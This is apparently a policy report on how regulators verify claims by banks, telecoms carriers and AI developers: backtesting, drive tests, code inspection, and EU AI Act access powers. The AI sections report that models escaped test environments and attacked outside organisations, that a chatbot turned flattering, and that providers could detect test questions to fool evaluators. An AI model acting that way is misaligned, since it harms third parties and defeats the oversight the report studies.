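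The odds in the table also assume that exceptions on different days are unrelated. In a crisis they bunch together, and in 2007 and 2008 several large banks had far more than ten in a year. The Committee had allowed for leniency after a sudden, lasting change in markets, though only in extraordinary circumstances, because one such change can cause many exceptions. It has since replaced the 1996 document with rules that base capital on the average loss across the worst days, but supervisors still count exceptions to a 99% VaR over a year.

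### Same borrowers, different estimates

A backtest compares a bank's predictions with its own results, so it is a poor way to tell which of two banks has the more cautious model. In 2013 the Basel Committee gave a group of large banks the same imaginary trading portfolios and asked each how much capital it would need. For one diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the gap arose because supervisors had imposed higher multipliers on some banks than on others. Much of the rest came from modelling choices, such as how many years of past prices to use.

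The Committee ran a similar exercise on loans with 32 banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how likely borrowers were to default and how much a bank would lose if they did. For a bank with capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, these differences could raise or lower the reported figure by up to two percentage points, though most banks were within one point.

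When banks assess the same hypothetical portfolio, supervisors can see how much their risk estimates differ but not which is most accurate, because nobody holds the portfolio and records its losses. The bank with the lowest risk estimate might have the best model. Banks also know that the supervisor is watching, and may take more care than usual.

Behn and colleagues found a similar comparison in real loans. From 2007, new Basel rules let banks use their own models for lending as well as trading. A bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year, and must hold more capital when the estimate is higher. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 chose this approach. They had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, these banks estimated default risk for all their company loans, but only some of the estimates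 affected their capital.

Many companies borrowed from two such banks, one that had already moved the relevant portfolio and one that had not yet done so. Both banks estimated the same quantity, because a company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on them all. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital. For a typical loan, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under their own models, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

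The banks seem to have known that they were understating risk, because they charged higher interest rates on the loans they assessed with their own models, even though their estimates implied that these loans were safer. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital. It was smaller for the few companies rated by an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could easily have compared the bank's estimate with the agency's rating.

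The researchers don't allege fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate for it didn't suddenly drop. The understatement was greatest for loans made after the reform, which fits Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. One objection is that banks moved their best-understood portfolios first, so the loans under the two approaches may have differed. The researchers remove most of this problem by comparing estimates for the same company, and they also account for differences between banks in each year.

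German banks had to validate their approved models annually, but this didn't reveal the problem, partly because companies seldom default. The median estimate in the study was 0.38% a year, so a bank with 1,000 such borrowers would expect about four defaults a year. If the true probability were 0.5%, there would be about five, and one extra default wouldn't show that the model was wrong. In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated a larger total shortfall of 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which a big bank could have noticed. But the data began during a financial crisis, and a supervisor looking at one bank's defaults would have struggled to tell a biased model from a recession. Only the comparison with estimates that didn't affect capital separates the two.

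### The London Whale

In early 2012, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the US bank's spare deposits, built up an enormous position in credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders, one of whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, lost about $6 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a detailed account in March 2013.

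In January the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The bank temporarily raised its own limit and, at the end of the month, gave the office a new VaR model. The office's VaR halved overnight, from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders hadn't cut their positions. By the end of March they had increased the net size of the portfolio to $157 billion, from $51 billion at the start of the year.

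The bank's analysts believed that the old model overstated the risk, which was a legitimate reason to revise it. But the new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation partly blamed a formula error that lowered the VaR. The formula measured how much prices were moving. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which halved every result. If a price rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank couldn't determine how much of the fall in VaR was due to this mistake. In 1996 the Basel Committee had used a similar error, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, as an example of the most serious kind of model failure.

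In principle, a backtest should quickly expose a VaR that is half what it should be. If results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about one day in eight instead of the predicted one in a hundred, and there will be five such exceptions within about two months. But the official test applied to the bank's trading as a whole, where gains in one unit can offset losses in another. The Committee had suggested that banks also test their units separately. At JPMorgan, the internal reviewers asked for only limited backtesting of the new model before they approved it.

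The outcomes were unreliable too, because the traders valued their own positions. A backtest validates a company's claim only if someone else controls the record of what happened. The traders had been using the midpoint of market prices, but they began to pick more favourable prices. According to the Senate subcommittee, by mid-March they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, when the loss at midpoint prices would have been $593 million.

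JPMorgan's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency that kept about 65 examiners at the bank. The bank told the OCC in routine reports that the office had exceeded its limit and that a new model would reduce its VaR, but the subcommittee found that the agency didn't follow up. The OCC also failed to notice when the bank stopped sending some reports on the office's performance, and it learned the size of the position from newspapers in April. On 10 May the bank abandoned the new model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

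The subcommittee also criticised JPMorgan for withholding information and misleading the OCC, so more attentive examiners might still have been fooled for a while. But even without the spreadsheet, they could have asked why the reported risk had halved during a breach when the positions had not shrunk.

### Effective challenge, and the 2026 revision

In April 2011, less than a year before JPMorgan adopted its model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check such models. Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning that people independent of a model's developers should examine it critically and be able to get it changed. These people need technical skill, an incentive to look for faults, and enough influence that managers act on what they find.

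JPMorgan had a separate model review group, which approved the new VaR model. The bank's investigation found that the Chief Investment Office had pressed for a quick decision, and that the reviewers may have overlooked visible flaws as a result. A supervisor who checked only whether the bank had a review group and whether that group had approved the model would have found no problem.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing. It also keeps backtesting and other forms of "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's output with real events. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can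 still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, provided that it considers extra limits or closer monitoring.

The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The exclusion probably wouldn't have covered JPMorgan's VaR model, because its spreadsheets did statistical calculations, but a bank could easily misread the definition as permission to check spreadsheets less carefully.

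The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. For a chatbot, a bank has to work out suitable controls from its general risk-management practices. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the changes by the consultancy KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

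The technical case for the exclusion is that the guidance defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's reply to a customer usually isn't an estimate of anything. But other parts of the guidance would apply to AI systems without much difficulty. A bank can list the AI systems it uses, give independent staff the authority to challenge them, and test a vendor's product even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance already recommends all of this for conventional models.

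### Which AI claims can be backtested

Some AI systems make a steady stream of predictions that regulators can later compare with outcomes. A fraud detector scores each card payment, and within a few weeks customers report most of the payments they didn't make. If the vendor claims that no more than one in 10,000 payments with a low score is fraudulent, a regulator can count the reported fraud among those payments. A loan-scoring model takes longer to check, since borrowers may not default for a year or more.

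Even with these systems, some mistakes can go unnoticed. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A lender can solve this, at some cost, by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject. When hospital software correctly warns that a patient will decline, doctors may treat the patient in time to prevent it, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

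A chatbot's answers don't automatically produce a result like a bank's daily profit or loss, so someone has to grade a sample to check a claim that fewer than one answer in a thousand contains a serious error. A company that grades its own chatbot's answers is in the same position as JPMorgan's traders. Some tasks do produce a partial result. For instance, if a model writes software, a regulator can count how often engineers later have to undo its changes.

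Even a company that updates its model often could gather a large sample before replacing it. A popular chatbot may have millions of conversations a day, while a bank collects only about 20 daily results in a month. But the conversations aren't independent. When one user publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it, and the failures cluster as exceptions do in a market crash.

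For rare and very serious harms, such as helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands, regulators have almost no outcomes to count. Suppose a developer claims that its model will contribute to such a disaster no more than once in 100 years, when the true rate is once in ten. The chance of a year without a disaster is 99% at the claimed rate and 90% at the true rate, so one such year is very weak evidence for the claim. Even at the true rate, there is a 35% chance of ten years in a row without a disaster, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. If a disaster did happen, the regulator would get its evidence too late to prevent the harm.

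Bank regulators face this difficulty themselves. The Basel formula for loans aims to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank has records long enough to test that. Supervisors rely on theory for extreme losses and check the default rates that go into the formula, since defaults happen often enough to count. An AI regulator could likewise ask a developer to predict how many lesser incidents will occur each month, such as users getting past a safeguard or an AI agent acting without permission, and compare the prediction with the count. This would test how well the developer understands its system, but the regulator would still need an unproven theory to estimate the chance of a disaster from those incidents.

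The developer would also detect and report most of the incidents itself, so the count could fall because the system had become safer or because the company was looking less hard. In the German study, banks' interest rates revealed risks that their official estimates understated. A regulator could similarly compare the figures an AI company reports with those it uses for its own decisions, such as how much liability insurance to buy.

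## Field measurement and code inspection: telecoms

Drug regulators and bank supervisors work mostly from records that companies produce. Telecoms authorities can also measure a mobile network themselves, since anyone with a phone can do so at a given spot. If their government has enough bargaining power, they can read the software that runs the network too. The United States tried measurement to check carriers' coverage maps, and the United Kingdom tried code inspection on equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

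### One provider's false filing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, reports regularly on how many Americans can get fast internet at home. It based these figures on Form 477, in which each provider listed the areas it served.

The form's rules favored providers. Providers listed census blocks, the smallest areas the US census uses, and the FCC counted a whole block as served if a provider served one building in it. Some western blocks cover more than 250 square miles. Providers could also list blocks where they had no customers, if they could connect someone there within a normal waiting time.

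In February 2019 the FCC announced that the number of Americans without a fixed connection at its benchmark speed had fallen during 2017 from 26.1 million to 19.4 million. The benchmark was 25 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 3 for uploads. Two weeks later Free Press (2019), an advocacy group that had analysed the same filings, told the agency in a letter that much of the fall came from one company's mistake. BarrierFree, a small provider based on Fire Island, New York, had reported fibre connections at 940 Mbps in nearly 1.5 million blocks, home to almost 62 million people. Six months earlier it had reported none. It seemed to have listed every block in seven states and the District of Columbia. Its website offered wireless service at up to 25 Mbps and no fibre.

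Without BarrierFree's filing, 21.3 million people lacked service, so the number had fallen by about 18%, not 26%. The company's false claim to serve 62 million people lowered that number by only 1.9 million because most of them could already get 25 Mbps from another company. At 250 Mbps, which fewer companies offered, the same filing raised the number of people counted as served from 93 million to 124 million.

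The FCC had held the filing for almost eleven months. *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, Dissenting* lists four warning signs: the company's impossible growth, its claimed 100% coverage of every state, speeds that didn't fit its wireless technology, and the claim that all of New York State suddenly had fibre. A simple automatic check could have caught at least the first two. Starks also found it "incredible" that such a large correction left the report's conclusion unchanged. Overlap with other providers partly explains this, but he had a point that the conclusion seemed to depend very little on the data.

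The agency circulated a corrected draft with the figure of 21.3 million in May 2019, according to Speed Matters' *FCC revises the 2019 Broadband Deployment Report*. BarrierFree told MediaPost that the upload process had misread part of its submission. In 2020 the FCC proposed to fine the company $163,912, the legal maximum. Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes $163.9K Fine Against BarrierFree* lists grounds including a missing return, false statements to investigators, and filings that showed more subscribers than there were homes in the areas concerned. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Fines Form 477 Failures, ‘Rip and Replace’ Worries Rural Providers* reports that officials called it the first fine over inaccurate Form 477 filings.

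Free Press could find the error because the filings were public and the claim was absurd. It also mentioned another wireless company that claimed to cover blocks with a combined population of more than 28 million, but Free Press admitted that it had no way to verify this. Checking a plausible exaggeration requires measuring coverage in the field.

### The drive tests

The FCC did that for mobile coverage. It was planning to spend $4.5 billion on 4G service in rural areas and needed to know which areas already had it. Carriers draw their coverage maps with propagation models, software that predicts signal strength from the position and power of each mast, the terrain, and obstacles such as trees. The FCC told carriers to map the places where a phone should download at 5 Mbps or more, with a probability of at least 80% at the edge of each mast's range. Averaged over the whole area a mast serves,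 the probability is about 92%.

Forty-eight carriers filed coverage maps with the FCC in January 2018. The agency then let others challenge the maps, and 21 challengers submitted 20.8 million speed tests. Of the valid tests in areas the carriers claimed to cover, 87% fell short of 5 Mbps. But the challengers could choose where to test, and some were rural carriers that stood to gain if the FCC declared an area unserved. The agency decided to collect its own data.

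The FCC's *Mobility Fund Phase II Coverage Maps Investigation Staff Report*, released in December 2019, describes the method. Between November 2018 and April 2019, field agents mounted Samsung Galaxy S9 phones inside cars and drove nearly 10,000 miles along six planned routes through 12 states. An app ran a test about every 20 seconds. On most routes, the agents drove the same roads again in the opposite direction so that a brief network fault wouldn't look like a permanent gap. They discarded any test outside the area the carrier claimed to cover.

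| Carrier | Tests | Reached 5 Mbps | No 4G signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 16,298 | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| T-Mobile | 6,095 | 63.2% | 21.3% |
| U.S. Cellular | 2,256 | 45.0% | 38.0% |

Overall, 62.3% of the 24,649 tests reached the required speed. No carrier reached 80% on any route, and the best result was Verizon's 74.6% in Montana.

Verizon objected that its model assumed a stationary phone outdoors, whereas a car weakens the signal. The agents had also run 5,916 tests outside parked cars, at 42 places mostly near the edge of coverage. At 20 of these places, at least 80% of tests succeeded. At eight, none did, though four of those were places in Arizona where the agents ran five tests or fewer. The evidence is much stronger from Thoreau, New Mexico, where all 221 tests of Verizon's network failed.

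The agents tested where people had complained, so the 62.3% doesn't estimate how accurate the maps were nationally. Tests taken 20 seconds apart on one road also tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points that would come from testing at random points across the claimed coverage doesn't apply. Vermont's own testers had found that only 4% of tests on U.S. Cellular's network reached 5 Mbps, while the FCC found 45% in the same state. Both results contradict the carrier's map, but they differ greatly on how bad the service was.

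The agents also learned little about coverage away from roads or inside homes. In Vermont they drove in early March, when the trees were bare and blocked less signal than they do in summer.

The FCC staff asked carriers about their models and subpoenaed Verizon and U.S. Cellular to find out why the maps were wrong. Verizon had ignored the uplink, the signal from the phone to the mast. A phone has to confirm that data has arrived, so it can't download anything if its signal doesn't reach the mast. Verizon argued that the rules didn't allow it to include the uplink. The staff disagreed, but they couldn't show that the omission had made much difference to the map. They suspected that some models set the minimum signal strength too low or didn't account enough for terrain, but they couldn't explain every discrepancy.

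The FCC cancelled the $4.5 billion programme and planned a $9 billion fund for 5G instead, according to Speed Matters' *FCC investigation finds Verizon and T-Mobile exaggerated coverage maps*. It didn't fine the carriers and only reminded the industry of the penalties for false filings. An FCC official quoted in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC* said the investigation had not found a clear breach of a specific rule, because the carriers had used industry-standard models. U.S. Cellular said it had warned the agency that its instructions would produce overstated maps. A carrier could therefore have followed the required process and still filed an inaccurate map.

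### Letting the public challenge the map

The staff recommended that carriers submit speed measurements along with their maps, and that the FCC form a team to audit them. They advised against letting outsiders challenge mobile maps point by point, because single speed tests vary so much and the process takes a lot of time. In March 2020, however, Congress passed the Broadband DATA Act, which required data for individual locations and ways to verify it, including challenges from the public (FCC, 2026).

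The resulting National Broadband Map went online in November 2022. By the end of May 2023, the FCC had sent internet providers more than 4 million challenges to their claims, according to NACo's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) updates National Broadband Map to reflect resolved challenges*. Benton Institute's *Three Takeaways from Version 2 of the FCC’s National Broadband Map* reports that over 3.7 million had been resolved. The FCC had also added nearly three million buildings to the map and removed nearly two million, including some garages and sheds.

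Those numbers measure how much people used the process, but not how accurate the map became. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the accuracy of the map's data "uncertain" in *Broadband Programs* (2025) because the FCC had not assessed whether its checks were good enough. Small communities and providers also find the challenge process burdensome, according to GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026). Errors may therefore last longest in the places that most need the subsidies.

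The number of challenges has since dropped, according to comments by NTCA (2026), an association of rural providers. This could mean that the map has improved or that people have given up. The comments oppose an FCC proposal to ask for less evidence, and sometimes none, when a provider wants to put coverage back on the map. NTCA's members have an interest in the matter because a rival's exaggerated coverage can make an area ineligible for subsidy, but this also gives them a reason to look for exaggerations.

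### Reading Huawei's code

A speed test can't show whether an attacker could take control of a mast. Huawei's equipment was widely used in British networks, and the government worried about its security. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the government and the company.

Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their clearance and had the final say over which products they examined. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and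 the telecoms industry. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, but they didn't assess the quality of its technical work.

The centre produced very critical findings even though Huawei owned it. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's promised improvements had worked.

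The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, in four releases, plus 304 partial copies. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to fix every copy, and they are likely to miss some. The newer version was much better, with only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

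The inspectors also counted how often the software used unsafe functions to copy data. An unsafe function doesn't check whether the data fits in the space set aside for it, so an attacker can send an overlong message and overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited such functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were to unsafe versions.

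In places, the source code made the compiler (the program that turns it into machine instructions) replace a safe function with an unsafe one. Someone reading the rest of the code would have seen only the safe name. The board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice". The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and didn't believe the Chinese state had caused them.

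The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. It had also rejected Huawei's plan to repair the base station software. Two years later, the board reported in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but that the overall quality of its software had not improved during the year. Access to the code let the inspectors find faults, and the NCSC and the operators could press for repairs, but none of them could make Huawei better at developing software.

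Ownership gave Huawei some practical influence. In 2020 it missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre had requested, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products. The board judged that the late deliveries had done no harm, but it insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice again.

Reading code also has limits, even when the inspectors are fully independent. How dangerous a flaw is depends partly on how an operator has set up its network and whether an attacker can reach the equipment. Huawei tested some builds in the exact configuration that an operator planned to use, and the board warned that this could hide faults that appear only when the settings change.

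### Was it the same code?

The inspectors read source code, which people write and can understand. But network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had built its binaries from different source code, the centre would have been inspecting the wrong software.

To rule this out, the centre wanted to establish "binary equivalence". Its staff would compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. The two could differ, since a binary may contain the time it was created, for example, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

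Huawei's way of building software made this very difficult. Some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source. The virtual machines it used to build its products contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number had different contents. By the 2018 report, the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

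In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted whether it was worth continuing the exercise until Huawei had rebuilt its whole process. But by the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, eight product builds met the NCSC's requirement, and Huawei had promised that from that December every official release of the network products it sold in Britain would meet it too.

By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. US sanctions had changed which components Huawei could use, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some products. Even a perfect match would have shown that the inspectors had the right code but, as the board pointed out, not whether that code was secure.

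### Is the tested model the one customers use?

An agency that tests an AI model has the same problem, but it is easier to solve in one respect. Weights do not need to be compiled, so a tester can examine the same file that the company's servers load. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and matching hashes show that two files are identical.

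But customers use the whole product, which also includes filters, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and software that spreads requests over thousands of chips. The company can change any of these within minutes and can give different users different versions at the same time.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. That put it in second place. The version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the tuning, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer.

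Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users noticed that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version a few days after the update. The company said its tests before release had looked good, but none had measured flattery. An evaluation of GPT-4o from early April would have described a different product from the one people were using under the same name at the end of the month.

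A model's behaviour can change even when nobody has retrained it or rewritten its instructions. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in its serving systems had made its Claude models' answers worse over several weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, and checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed it either, because the weights had not changed.

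An agency could look for such differences with the AI equivalent of a drive test. It would send the same questions to the live service and to a reference copy of the tested version, then compare the answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently, and the agency has to compare large samples. Suppose the tested version refuses 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request and the live one only 90%. If the agency accepts the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 430 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 99.9% and 99.8%, it needs about 23,500 from each, although in both cases the live version fails to refuse twice as often as the tested one.

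The Stanford researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more general test, which looks for any difference between two sets of answers. They tried it on companies that offered access to Meta's Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. *Model Equality Testing*, which they presented at a conference in 2025, reports that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from the reference. Such a difference can arise without cheating. Many companies round the weights to save memory, for instance, which changes the output slightly. An agency can't make this comparison for a model whose weights are secret unless it has a legal right to a reference copy or the developer agrees to run one.

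Comparing answers works less well against a company that wants to hide a substitution. It could send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise the test questions and answer those with the approved one. Will Cai and colleagues studied such tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that checks on text alone did not reliably detect subtle changes. The paper also discusses chips that can produce a signed record of the software they are running. A regulator would need that record to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights.

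Inspectors can make evasion harder by using ordinary customer accounts and testing at unannounced times with new questions. They would still miss some of what the FCC's drivers missed. A new account lacks the months of stored conversations that a chatbot may use to answer a regular user, and a test in English in the morning may reveal little about a long conversation in Finnish at night.

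## Documents and model access that the law can compel

An agency that tests a chatbot through ordinary customer accounts can't see the model's weights, the filters around it or the company's own test results. The European Commission has been able to demand all three since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests three weeks later. California and New York instead rely on companies to publish safety documents and report incidents, and can sue if a document is false.

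### From a request to a fine

The EU rules apply to "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market. Most providers have to document how they trained and tested their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category based mainly on training compute, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

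The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be harmless, and the Commission must warn the provider about this risk of a fine.

The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This optional step helps officials work out what to ask for before they demand access to the model.

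Under *Article 92* of the Act, whose official text the European Commission publishes online, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly. It can do this to check compliance when an Article 91 request has not produced enough information, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

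Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model that runs only on its provider's servers, but would do little about weights that the public has already downloaded.

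According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), a provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The same limit applies to a provider that breaks the underlying rules, so a company with something to hide can't lower its maximum fine by keeping the examiners out.

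The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It has five years from the conduct to act, and each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

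### The first requests

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". He says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

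More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and training data, and went especially to companies that had not joined earlier voluntary talks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the topics but did not name the companies.

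The requests followed two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details.

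Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post by OpenAI, whose model had caused it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the Act, but in either case the first account came from the company.

Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.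 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Most of these questions are about past events and procedures, so the Commission can answer them from documents. But it has few ways to check a company's count of its own incidents, since the company's monitoring system usually detects them. An employee who knows of an unreported incident could use the whistleblower channel that the AI Office has opened. The office has also opened two complaint channels, one for the public and one for businesses that build on the models.

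By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine, so its power to demand access to a model was still untested.

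The two companies may also argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It doesn't exempt "testing in real-world conditions", but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape hardly resembles. Stanciuc's article mentions the counter-argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could demand evidence about models on sale but might get much less about what went wrong during development, when companies make many of their most serious discoveries.

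### What examiners can ask to see

The Act mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", and access to source code. The implementing regulation is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure on which the model runs, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access may include everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission must match its request to the purpose of the evaluation, so it can demand the weights only when that purpose calls for them.

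The law can also set minimum speeds for model access. Without them, a company could comply with a request for access and still supply an interface too slow to be useful. At one answer every ten seconds, collecting the about 23,500 answers needed to detect a fall in refusals from 99.9% to 99.8% would take nearly three days, and a thorough evaluation might include hundreds of such comparisons.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the examiners' work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the provider from reading the test questions and patching the model's answers to them. But the examiners work on the provider's computers, so they need enough access to the infrastructure to confirm that the logging has stopped.

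In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take the access levels that Casper and colleagues defined in 2024 and apply them to newer laws. The regulation also covers the hosting infrastructure, which an examiner needs to see to find out what customers actually receive:

| Access | What an examiner can establish | What remains uncertain |
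|---|---|---|
| API | That the model can do something dangerous, or how often it fails on a given set of inputs | Whether the model or a filter produced a safe answer |
| Documents, training data and source code | Which tests the company ran on which version, and whether the test questions were in the training data | Whether the records are complete |
| Probabilities for each possible word | How close the model came to giving a different answer | How it would behave on very different inputs |
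| Weights and internal computation | Whether slight retraining brings out a hidden ability, and which internal signals accompany an answer | Whether the model has a property that nobody knows how to detect |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which model, filters and standing instructions customers receive | Whether the company changes them after the visit |

None of these levels replaces the others. An examiner who has only the weights may never find out that the company saw a dangerous result in its own tests and left it out of its report.

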